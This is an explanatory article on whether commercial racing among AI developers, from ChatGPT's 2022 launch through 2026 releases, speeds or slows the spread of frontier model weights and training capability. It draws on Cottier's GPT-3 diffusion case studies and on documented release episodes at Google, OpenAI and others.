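# Competitive pressure to release AI models and the spread of frontier capabilities

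## What are competitive pressure and proliferation?

In the artificial intelligence (AI) industry, competitive pressure is the loss of users, money, staff or standing that a developer expects if it fails to act when a rival does. Proliferation is the spread of capable AI models to more organisations and people who can build or run them without the original developer's control. The effect of competitive pressure on proliferation became a subject of debate after November 2022, when the US company OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT, which won a mass audience within weeks, and other companies hurried to match it. Some observers think this rush gives more people and organisations access to the most capable models sooner. Others think it makes companies secretive and makes competing so expensive that few can follow.

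### Models, weights and who holds them

Here, a developer is an organisation that trains its own models. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples it is fed. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) describe weights as the parameters that define how a model behaves, and as the product of a very resource-intensive process. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill about 350 gigabytes, more than four times the memory of the best AI chip on sale in 2022. A file of that size is easy to copy, but running the model takes compute, meaning chips and the software and data centres that support them.

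A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a model can fall behind the frontier without changing. A developer at the frontier is a leader, and a developer behind it is a follower.

Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's own service or a licensed host. The weights stay on machines that the developer or host controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban a user, or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them privately and train them further. Özcan and colleagues avoid calling such models "open-source" because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data and much of the code, which are needed to rebuild the model from scratch. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open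 Weight Models on Cyber?* describes how a developer that releases weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, control who has access, and recall copies. Licence terms do little to restore that control, because the developer can rarely enforce them.

People disagree about whether this loss of control is a danger or a protection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that making some models' weights public could enable acute misuse, while keeping other models' weights private could hold back open science or concentrate a great deal of power.

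### How ChatGPT put pressure on rivals

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", saying it wanted to learn about its strengths and weaknesses from users. OpenAI (2022) explained in its launch post that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further for a narrower purpose) from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. For the fine-tuning, people wrote sample conversations and then ranked alternative answers, and OpenAI trained the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. OpenAI had therefore held most of this capability for months before the public got free access to it through a chat interface.

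The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* by Hu (2023) of Reuters. TikTok took about nine months to reach that number and Instagram took two and a half years, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT user base has grown faster than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), a note from the US technology think tank ITIF. UBS based its estimate on web-traffic data, so it is rough. OpenAI's own figures count weekly users and start later: 100 million in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025, and 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. More than 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat's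 *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

In December 2022 Grant and Metz reported in *The New York Times* that Google's management had declared a "code red". (Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said he had not used the phrase himself, though Fortune's *Google's search dominance made it complacent until now* (2023) points out that he did not deny that there had been a code red.) Google had reason to worry, because advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and a person who gets a direct answer from a chatbot has little reason to click on an advertisement beside a list of links. Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that could rival ChatGPT, but releasing it would have endangered the same advertising income. It would also have endangered Google's reputation, since chatbots of the time mixed facts with made-up claims.

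Holding back was the comfortable choice for Google until ChatGPT made it a commercial risk. Grant and Metz describe Google reassigning staff, including some from its Trust and Safety department, to build and release AI products. By the following April, Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Microsoft's Bing, which by then had AI features, as the default search engine on its phones. Fortune put the contract at $3 billion a year.

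Users of chatbots can also leave easily. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 chatbot users in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which services they used, 82% used two or more. The respondents came mostly from technology forums and professional networks, so the figure is a poor guide to casual users. Being early may still help, since respondents whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had come to it from a competitor. If both findings hold more widely, developers have reason to hurry because they can lose users quickly and late arrivals have to overcome users' habits.

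### Four things that can spread

Diffusion is the spread of models, methods and know-how by any route. The term covers at least four different things, and people who argue about whether AI is "spreading" often mean different ones.

- Use of a model through a service. This is what ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users have. It needs only a browser, and often no money: OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* describes a free tier that advertising helps to pay for. OpenAI can change the model, limit it or switch it off.
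- The weights. A holder with enough hardware can run the model, alter it and strip out its safeguards, and needs nobody's permission to carry on.
- The ability to train such a model. This takes compute, data, skilled staff and methods that work, and an organisation that has it can go on to build the next model too. Distillation is a partial short cut. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a more powerful "teacher", which means that mere use of a service can help a follower towards a model of its own.
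- The knowledge that it can be done. A successful launch tells every competitor that the approach works and that customers want the result, even if the developer publishes nothing about its methods. No one can take this back.

Proliferation, in the strict sense, is the spread of model weights or the ability to train models, because only these give more actors a capable model outside the first developer's control. A billion people using ChatGPT is diffusion, but it doesn't by itself count as proliferation.

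A single event can increase the use of capable models while slowing growth in the number of organizations that hold them independently. In July 2026 OpenAI released a low-cost model called Luna at a fifth of the price of its strongest sibling, Sol. Later that month it cut Luna's price by 80%, to about a twenty-fifth of Sol's launch price. CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* reports that businesses with rising bills were turning to cheaper models, including open-weight ones from China. The cut made access through OpenAI's service cheaper, but it also weakened the case for downloading weights or training a model in-house for businesses that cared mainly about cost. Nobody has measured how many stayed with OpenAI for that reason, but the cut probably slowed the spread of independently held models.

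### Two opposing claims

One claim is that racing between developers spreads capable models. Developers release models earlier than they otherwise would because an unreleased model earns nothing while a rival gains users. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* makes a guarded version of this point, that ChatGPT's release "probably pushed others to deployment". On this view, followers who cannot sell their models give the weights away, and imitators copy whatever worked, with investors' funding.

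*Concentrating Intelligence*, by the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024), documents how quickly competitors caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 had a clear lead when they circulated a first draft in September 2023. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had passed the original GPT-4 on a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one. The ranking uses the scoring system of chess, in which a model that scores D points higher than another has a 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) chance of winning a comparison. The top model, also OpenAI's, scored 154 points above the original GPT-4, which gives it about a 71% chance of winning, but only 37 points above Google's best, which gives it about a 55% chance. The leading models had become what economists call substitutes, each good enough to replace the other for most purposes, so prices fell. OpenAI cut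 its price for a given amount of output by 92% in under twenty months.

Korinek and Vipra explain Meta's free Llama models the same way. Meta entered late, and its first Llama was clearly below the frontier. They argue that releasing its models for free was the only way Meta could matter in the market. Meta could afford this because it made its money from advertising and did not sell access to models. Elon Musk's company xAI reached third place in the ranking seventeen months after it was founded.

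The opposing claim is that racing slows the spread of capabilities through secrecy, cost and concentration. A developer in a close contest has reason to hide whatever gives it an edge, and Özcan and colleagues consider protecting competitive advantage a legitimate reason to withhold parts of a model. Each round of the contest also costs more. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for compute, and by late 2024 Microsoft alone had invested close to $14 billion. Training is largely a one-off expense, so the developer with the most users can pay the least per user. Korinek and Vipra expect such economies of scale to favour a few large firms in time, and discuss the risk that the market "tips", meaning that one firm's lead reinforces itself until the others cannot catch up.

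Several of the same facts support both claims. Prices that barely cover running costs are excellent for users but ruinous for a small developer that still has to recover what it spent on training. xAI's rise shows that new companies can still enter the market, but only if they are, as Korinek and Vipra put it, "willing to spend the requisite amounts". The two claims may also be about different things. Racing could widen access to services and lead to more open-weight models while fewer developers remain able to train a frontier model. As of mid-2026, AISI put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyberattack tasks, so in at least that field concentration had not left the followers far behind.

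### What would have happened without the race

Both claims are about cause, so testing either one requires comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if developers had not been racing. This method is familiar from the study of AI risk. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies judge a new model by its "marginal risk", the amount it adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose.

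The observed count of sixteen laboratories past GPT-4 is not enough to measure the effect of racing, which depends on how many would have got there without it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if cheaper chips and published research would have carried twelve past GPT-4 in the same period anyway, racing accounts for four. If only two would have got there, it accounts for fourteen. If twenty would have got there in a calmer industry because developers would have been less secretive, racing held four back.

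A fast-growing market is weak evidence of competitive pressure. The Gemini app has a billion monthly users by Google's count, and Meta claimed more than a billion for its assistant in 2025, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. These totals show that people want chatbots, but they might have grown nearly as fast if a few companies in no hurry had met that demand. Better hardware and shared research also increase both competition and the spread of capabilities, so the two would rise together even if neither caused the other. Proliferation can also cause competitive pressure rather than result from it. When know-how leaks to more developers, more of them get close to the lead, and each has more rivals to fear.

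The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 shows that the effect of competitive pressure depends on whether what spreads is the ability to build a system or public access to it. Google already had LaMDA in limited testing. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reported at the launch that Google's sister laboratory DeepMind had built a comparable chatbot, Sparrow, but had decided against releasing it on security grounds. Neither company needed a race to learn how to train such a system. ChatGPT plausibly changed when the public could use one from either company, but it is hard to say by how much, since Google's reluctance suggests the wait would otherwise have been long, while its limited testing suggests a shorter one.

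How much competition contributed to proliferation also depends on which competition one imagines removing. If only ChatGPT's success were removed, OpenAI would still have had Microsoft's money and a stronger model on the way, and other developers would still have had the GPT-3-style models they had built before ChatGPT. With no commercial rivalry at all, much of that money might never have come, and it is doubtful that GPT-4 would have existed.

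## How did capable models spread before ChatGPT?

The thirty months between GPT-3 and ChatGPT provide the best available evidence of how capable models spread when nobody was racing for a mass audience. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and sold access through an API, which let customers' software send requests to the model. The buyers were mostly programmers, and no rival was losing ordinary users to it. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), which Ben Cottier wrote during a fellowship at the think tank Rethink Priorities, traces who caught up with GPT-3, when, and how.

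### Cottier's case studies

Cottier spent roughly 500 hours on the project, mostly between April and August 2022, and studied nine language models, including GPT-3. The evidence came from public documents and from interviews or emails with about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

Cottier calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it learns by predicting the next piece of text, uses all its weights for every prediction, and took at least 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. A common approximation for the number of operations is 6 × weights × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. GPT-3's 175 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens give about 3.15 × 10^23. PanGu-alpha, from Huawei and several Chinese partners, has more weights (207 billion) but was trained on only about 40 billion tokens, which gives about 5 × 10^22, below the threshold.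 Cottier studied it anyway, along with one other model that fell short. The number of operations is an imperfect measure of ability because developers can use them inefficiently, but comparing abilities directly is even harder because developers report results on different tests and in different languages.

Cottier acknowledges that many of the estimates span a factor of ten, that the cases are few and come from one narrow field, and that many of the conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. The ranges quoted below are 90% intervals, meaning Cottier thought the true value was 90% likely to fall within them.

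### Who caught up, and when

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind finished training a better model, Gopher, that December. The first model as good as GPT-3 with widely shared weights was OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3 that Meta published in May 2022, 23 months after the original.

| Model | Developer | Finished training | Made public | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | October 2019 (estimate) | May 2020 | Kept |
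| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | Kept |
| PaLM | Google | November 2021 (estimate) | April 2022 | Kept |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (weaker than GPT-3) | EleutherAI | January 2022 | February 2022 | Open |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | On approval |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | July 2022 | Open |

The seven months run from the publication of GPT-3 to the end of Gopher's training. DeepMind finished training Gopher about 14 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-3, and the public did not hear of Gopher until 19 months after GPT-3 was published.

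The 23-month figure is probably too low. Cottier counted a copy as successful if it scored within two percentage points of the original on the tests both had taken, and OPT-175B barely qualified. Readers objected that people who used it found it much worse than GPT-3. In January 2023 Cottier added a note agreeing that it was very likely worse overall, as was BLOOM, and told one reader that a fresh study would probably not count OPT-175B as a successful copy. Meta also gave the weights only to approved researchers, so "widely shared" needs qualifying. Cottier guessed that about 1,000 people were eligible. In mid-November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT, Cottier was 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download immediately.

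The ability to train such models spread sooner than the weights did. Before OPT-175B, Cottier counted nine other GPT-3-like models, from developers including Google, DeepMind, the Korean internet company Naver, China's Baidu and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs. None of them made its weights widely available. They changed the size, the language or the training method rather than trying to copy GPT-3 exactly, probably because a new result wins more attention than a repeat.

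### Why a copy cost a seventh of the original

Cottier estimates that compute for the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 ($5 million to $33 million) and $1.7 million for OPT-175B ($1.5 million to $2.3 million). Including experiments and failed runs, the totals were about $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B.

Most of the fall came from better chips. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, and Meta used its successor, the A100, which cost about the same to rent. The A100 has 2.5 times the peak speed and, in the version Meta used, 2.5 times the memory, so a large model needs fewer chips. Meta also reported using 47% of its chips' peak speed, compared with 21% for GPT-3. Together, the higher peak speed and the greater use of it give a gain of about 5.6 times, which accounts for most of the sevenfold drop, although developers may not all measure use of peak speed in the same way.

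In March 2022, too late for Meta to benefit, DeepMind published research showing that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion weights, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, should match GPT-3 with about a third of the operations. DeepMind shared this finding publicly while it was one of the three leading developers of language models.

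### What held followers back

Compute was the main obstacle. The developers that succeeded each had between $1 million and $10 million to spend on it, and on average a project's compute cost about 16 times as much as its salaries (3 to 81 times). Training text was cheap by comparison. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one.

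Expertise came second, and salaries understate its importance because a skilled team needs less compute. Cottier sets this out in a simple model:

budget = K × Q × C × D / U

Q is the number of operations in the final run, and C is the rental price of one operation on a chip at full speed. For a copy of GPT-3 on A100 chips, Q × C is about $0.8 million. K is the total compute divided by the compute in the final run, so it rises with every failed attempt. D is the fraction of the rental price that the developer pays, and U is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that it achieves. A top laboratory that owns its chips might have K = 2, D = 0.3 and U = 0.5, and pay about $1 million. A less experienced team on rented chips might have K = 5, D = 0.63 and U = 0.3, and pay about $8.6 million for the same model. The real relationship is surely messier, as Cottier concedes, but the formula explains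 why the same project could be routine for Google and out of reach for a university.

EleutherAI, a volunteer collective formed to replicate GPT-3, didn't have enough compute to do so. It instead produced GPT-NeoX-20B, a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Sid Black, the model's main contributor, estimated a 40–50% chance that the team had the necessary skill and lacked only the chips. Cottier thought this was overconfident, since the team never faced the problems that appear at full scale.

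### What sped them up

Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 first among the accelerating factors, sponsored compute second and open software tools third.

GPT-3's publicity came from its early users rather than from the paper, which OpenAI had written to be dull and released without a blog post. For six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. They rose sharply after 11 July 2020, when people with early access to the API began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working software. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, examines how OpenAI controlled access to GPT-3 and its predecessor, GPT-2, drawing on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. Cottier quotes Shevlane's count of tweets mentioning GPT-3, which rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours in little over a week.

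The same capability drew little notice when presented as a set of results, but much more once people could watch it work. That is the best reason in this history to expect a popular product to make other developers follow faster. But Cottier is very uncertain whether the excitement changed what any particular leading developer did, so ranking publicity first is a judgement call.

Sponsorship mattered most to groups that could not pay for their own compute. The cloud company CoreWeave was starting out and wanted someone to test its hardware on large models, so it gave EleutherAI free compute. French research agencies paid about €3 million for the compute used to train BLOOM, a model built by BigScience, an open collaboration centered on the AI company Hugging Face. These sponsors helped smaller groups get close to the capabilities that leading developers had in 2020, but the leading developers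 had advanced further by the time they did.

### The diffusion cascade

A developer can keep its model secret and still not remain the only one with the capability, because others publish what is needed to reproduce it, one piece at a time. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade. Nvidia's training software, Megatron-LM, is the clearest example.

1. In 2019 Nvidia built an 8-billion-weight model called Megatron, closely modelled on GPT-2, and published the training code that September. It kept the trained model. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2 told Shevlane that with this code and enough money a high-school student could do it.
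2. In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training settings in its paper, but not the software that had trained it. Followers still had to work out how to divide the job among hundreds or thousands of chips.
3. In April 2021 researchers working on Megatron-LM published a method that combines three ways of dividing it: giving groups of chips different training text, giving them different layers of the model, and splitting the calculations inside a layer. The public code put the method into practice.
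4. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all used Megatron-LM to train their own models. Black found it frustrating to adapt but very fast.
5. Some of these followers then published pieces of their own. EleutherAI had assembled a large public collection of training text, and Meta used part of it for OPT-175B.

The code mainly saved work and did little to reduce compute costs. Small teams needed this help most. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would have finished two months sooner and Meta two weeks sooner.

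Rivalry between developers explains little of this cascade. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when more people train models, and free code encourages them to train on Nvidia's hardware. A free trained model might have reduced its sales, since people could use it instead of training their own. A supplier that gains from more training would help followers whether or not the leaders were racing.

### How much GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind

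Google and DeepMind had the chips, data and engineers to build something like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. According to Cottier, they lacked the insight that a much larger model of the same kind, trained on more text, would be so much more useful, and that the gains were predictable. An OpenAI paper from January 2020 had described this pattern in smaller models, and GPT-3 confirmed that it held for a much larger one. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward both organisations' work on scaling up language models by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months.

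To reach that estimate, Cottier first asked how early GPT-3 was. Extending the average trend in training compute put a model of its size about 25 months later than GPT-3 appeared. Using the upper range of the data, which is more appropriate for a record-breaking model, put it only two months later. A researcher who had trained large models suggested about a year. With weights of 30%, 50% and 20%, these average to 11 months. Cottier then cut the figure to six months by intuition, because interest in such models had been growing since 2018 and a former Google engineer, Iulia Turc, had found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. The 11-month average is fragile because about two of those months come from a single noisy trend line that predicted October 2026.

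The testimony supports the direction of the estimate but doesn't establish its size. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" at DeepMind. But he also said DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models soon after October 2019, before GPT-3 was public. Turc thought Google clearly had the resources to build such a model first, and doubted only whether it would have made this a priority. The timing of other models also offers some support for the estimate. No other developer announced a GPT-3-like model until Naver did in May 2021, a year after GPT-3 appeared. That was more than enough time to build one, so most of these projects probably started after GPT-3's release.

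Even if the six-month estimate is right, it does not measure competitive pressure. Cottier could not separate the effects of inside knowledge, the paper and the later excitement. A laboratory may adopt an approach simply because it learns that the approach works, without fear of losing to a rival, and Irving's "push" is consistent with either motive.

### Holding results back

OpenAI and DeepMind both delayed publishing their results. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months sooner, and DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months sooner, if each had started writing as soon as training ended. Both seem to have waited partly because they wanted to delay wide access to a powerful model, though for Gopher's paper Cottier partly infers this from DeepMind's reasons for withholding the weights.

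A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that staff were under pressure the whole time they waited to publish, because it would be very damaging if someone else published first. In hindsight the risk looks small, since no comparable model became public for a year. Cottier finds it plausible that OpenAI published earlier than it needed to, to be first, but doesn't have enough evidence to be confident. If it did, OpenAI's belief that it was in a race made the idea spread sooner, even though no rival was close behind.

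Cottier thinks both delays slowed diffusion significantly but puts no number on the effect. Followers who started because of the GPT-3 paper would have started up to four months earlier if OpenAI had not delayed it. The effect of the Gopher delay is harder to see, because by then it was widely known that scale worked. DeepMind's delay mainly withheld its lessons about training models of that size.

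### From a research contest to a product race

GPT-3's history gives a rough minimum for how much models spread without a chatbot race. Within two years, about ten developers had trained comparable models, and the compute for a copy had become seven times cheaper. Some of the spread after 2022 would therefore have happened anyway, but it is hard to judge how much from one model, and GPT-3 may have been unusually hard to copy. Image generators spread much faster, and smaller companies soon matched OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Cottier attributes this to cost, because Stable Diffusion, one of the followers, took about a sixth of GPT-3's training operations and ran on newer chips, which made it perhaps 36 times cheaper to train.

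The motives for releasing models were also different before ChatGPT. Meta and BigScience released weights largely so that researchers could study large models, which the leading developers kept closed. Their releases are therefore poor evidence of what a company does when it is losing customers. Cottier did expect commercial motives to make the leading developers more secretive.

The six-month estimate doesn't automatically apply to ChatGPT. Google and DeepMind gained time in 2020 by learning that scaling up models improves them, which they could learn only once. By November 2022, both had already trained models better than GPT-3. ChatGPT instead made them fear losing users, which had not been a factor in the competition over GPT-3.

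## Does a rival's success make developers release sooner?

Building a new frontier model takes months, so a developer that fears losing users can respond within weeks only if it already has a model trained or nearly ready. The first thing a rival's success can change is therefore how long a developer waits to release a finished model. Three episodes since 2022 are documented well enough to compare what developers already had with what they then released. The main evidence comes from the developers' own executives, who usually have reasons to appear unhurried.

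### Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT

Google built Bard, its first answer to ChatGPT, on LaMDA, which was already in limited testing. 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT* reports that the teams Google had reassigned were aiming for a conference expected in May. Google launched a test version of Bard sooner, on 6 February 2023 (Fortune, 2023), less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. The public could sign up for it from late March.

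In October 2025, Sundar Pichai said that without ChatGPT, Google would have "probably launched our chatbot maybe a few months down the line", because it still had too many faults for people to accept it from Google, according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. This is the nearest thing to a first-hand counterfactual, but it is ambiguous. If the few months start at ChatGPT's launch, they end at about the time Bard opened to the public, and ChatGPT brought Bard's launch forward by little or nothing. If they start at Bard's launch, ChatGPT brought it forward by a few months. Pichai also had a reason to make the wait sound short, since holding back a working chatbot for years is embarrassing.

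Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot on 7 February, the day after Google's announcement. Much of the work predated ChatGPT. Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search, says in the company's *Building the New Bing* that OpenAI showed Microsoft its next GPT model in the summer of 2022, which prompted Microsoft to explore adding it to Bing. The trade-press article *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search* reports that Microsoft had been testing an earlier chatbot, codenamed Sydney, with users in India since late 2021.

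Microsoft was also competing with Google rather than with ChatGPT, which came from a company Microsoft had invested in. That week, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google in an interview quoted by Fortune, "I want people to know that we made them dance". ChatGPT's popularity may have persuaded Microsoft that this was the time to challenge Google, but Ribas gives no earlier launch plan to compare with the actual launch.

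Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, had a different reason to wait. According to NDTV, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2026 that the company had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out and held it back to avoid starting a race. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, when the race had already started and withholding the model could no longer prevent it. A rival's success can therefore bring a release forward by removing a reason for restraint, even if the developer has no customers yet to lose. Amodei's account is flattering to Anthropic and came more than three years later, but it fits the dates.

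### OpenAI after DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that, like OpenAI's o1, works through a problem in writing before answering. R1 performed nearly as well as o1, and DeepSeek reported a far lower training cost. Technology shares fell sharply on 27 January. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive and promised, "We will pull up some releases."

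That is as plain a statement of motive as any in the three episodes. It is much harder to find a release that OpenAI actually moved. The obvious candidate is o3-mini, which came out on 31 January, but BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* sets out an earlier timetable:

- In December 2024 OpenAI unveiled the model and said it could be out by the end of January, after outside researchers had tested it.
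- On 17 January, three days before DeepSeek released R1, Altman said OpenAI had settled on a final version and would release it in about two weeks.
- About a week later, Altman said that users of the free version of ChatGPT would get access too.

OpenAI therefore released o3-mini on schedule. R1 may have influenced the decision to include free users, which came after R1's release, but OpenAI might have wanted to include them all along. In his promise, which BGR reproduced in full, Altman did not say which releases OpenAI would bring forward. But in February OpenAI dropped its plans to release o3, the larger model, separately and decided to build its features into GPT-5 instead, TweakTown reported in *Sam Altman backpedals on release of o3, shortly after de-hyping 'superintelligence' claims*. OpenAI later reversed that decision and released o3 in April.

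Other US developers also launched models soon after R1, including xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both in February 2025. Work on these models must have been well advanced before R1 appeared. The release dates alone cannot show whether R1 shortened the final preparations by a few days or weeks.

### OpenAI after Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it outscored OpenAI's best models on many public tests. On 1 December Altman sent staff a "code red" memo, which Goldman (2025) compared with the alarm at Google three years earlier. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 and less than a month after its previous model, GPT-5.1.

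Accounts differ on whether Gemini 3 changed GPT-5.2's release date. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week*, citing unnamed insiders, reported that OpenAI had planned the release for later in December and brought it forward because of Gemini 3. Some employees asked for more time to improve the model, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo*. OpenAI executives denied that Gemini 3 had determined the date. Fidji Simo, who runs the company's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Max Schwarzer, who leads the team that refines models after their main training, told reporters that "this specific week we talked about many months ago", according to VentureBeat.

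Both sides' accounts imply that GPT-5.2 was essentially ready. Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that selected customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have completed it before the code red. OpenAI moved the release forward by at most 20 days if the insiders are right that it was originally planned for later in December, and not at all if Schwarzer is right.

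Even if Schwarzer's account is accurate, it would not rule out competition. Pichai had said publicly in October that Google would release Gemini 3 before the end of the year, and OpenAI could have planned its own release with that in mind. OpenAI also had a reason to deny that it had rushed, because it was facing lawsuits and criticism over rushing models to market, as Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) points out.

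The phrase "code red" is weaker evidence of panic than it sounds. OpenAI had used it several times before to focus staff on one goal, its research chief Mark Chen said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). This time OpenAI moved people and computing power to ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising, so competition slowed some launches even if it sped up another. According to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*, Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, which suggests that OpenAI had reacted to a larger loss than it suffered.

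OpenAI may now have less room to bring releases forward. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months after finishing training in August 2022. It released o3-mini two weeks after it had a final version. The comparison is rough because these periods start from different points, but a developer that already releases models within weeks of finishing them cannot release them months sooner by shortening that wait.

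### How often developers release models

Ten leading Chinese AI companies launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei cited by NDTV. NDTV counted at least 10 to 12 launches or updates that month from US developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. NDTV's count is looser because it includes variants of existing models, so the two counts do not show which country releases models faster.

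Releases certainly come faster than they did after GPT-3, when a year passed before another developer announced a comparable model. But a large number of launches is poor evidence that one prompts another. At 26 launches a month, there are about six each week, so a rival's launch will closely follow almost every one by chance. In early 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and many people on social media called GLM-5 a cheap alternative. Z.ai could not have trained such a model in a week. It might have chosen the release date because of Anthropic's launch, or the timing might have been a coincidence.

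Rivalry doesn't always produce a steady stream of stronger models either. In August 2026, the technology columnist Siegler (2026) described an apparent pause at the frontier in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back, and OpenAI had suspended some development over safety concerns. Siegler also lists less flattering explanations, including a chip shortage and runaway costs before the companies' planned stock-market listings.

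The US government had also begun to influence release dates. In June, according to The Information, Altman told staff that OpenAI would first offer GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that officials would approve access customer by customer. Altman presented this as the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible, so OpenAI still wanted a quick general release.

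The lull shows that competing developers don't always release as soon as they can. It is weaker evidence about whether one developer would wait if its rival didn't, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both holding back and neither was losing many users to a stronger model from the other. The lull is also consistent with the September counts, since a developer can publish several small updates in a month without releasing its most capable model.

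### What hurrying earns on Hugging Face

Developers have a reason to hurry if early releases get more attention. In *Racing to Release*, Liu, Kang and Yang (2026) looked for this advantage on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. They studied derivatives, which are models that people make by altering or further training another "base" model. Their approach comes from research on structural biology, where promising projects attract more competing teams, who finish faster and do worse work.

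They started with the 100 most downloaded base models from each month of 2024 and collected derivatives that appeared within 365 days of their base. After they removed likely spam, 66,935 derivatives of 805 base models remained. They measured crowding by counting how many derivatives of the same base came out in the same calendar week, and recognition by counting the "likes" each derivative had received by February 2026. The fitted relationship, leaving out a constant and adjustments for the month of the base model's release, is:

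log(likes) = −0.0011 × days since base − 0.0665 × log(crowding) + 0.2988 × log(own downloads) + 0.0597 × log(base downloads)

If the logarithms are natural, a derivative released 30 days later gets about 3% fewer likes, and one released in a week twice as crowded gets about 4.5% fewer. The penalty for lateness appeared in 11 of the 12 monthly groups and the penalty for crowding in 10, though the crowding penalty was statistically significant in only seven.

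Some of the lateness penalty may come from how likes were counted. The data include only each derivative's total likes as of one day in February 2026, so a derivative released eleven months after its base had almost a year less to collect likes than one released immediately. Adjusting for downloads helps because they also build up over time, but it probably doesn't remove the problem.

Liu and colleagues measured the reward for being early, but did not test whether competition made anyone release sooner. Their crowding result could even be a reason to wait. Taken at face value, their figures imply that a delay of up to six weeks would be worthwhile if it halved the number of competing releases. The stakes are very different from those at OpenAI or Google, since many derivatives are cheap to make and earn their creators only attention.

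### Cheaper updates, more compute and more money

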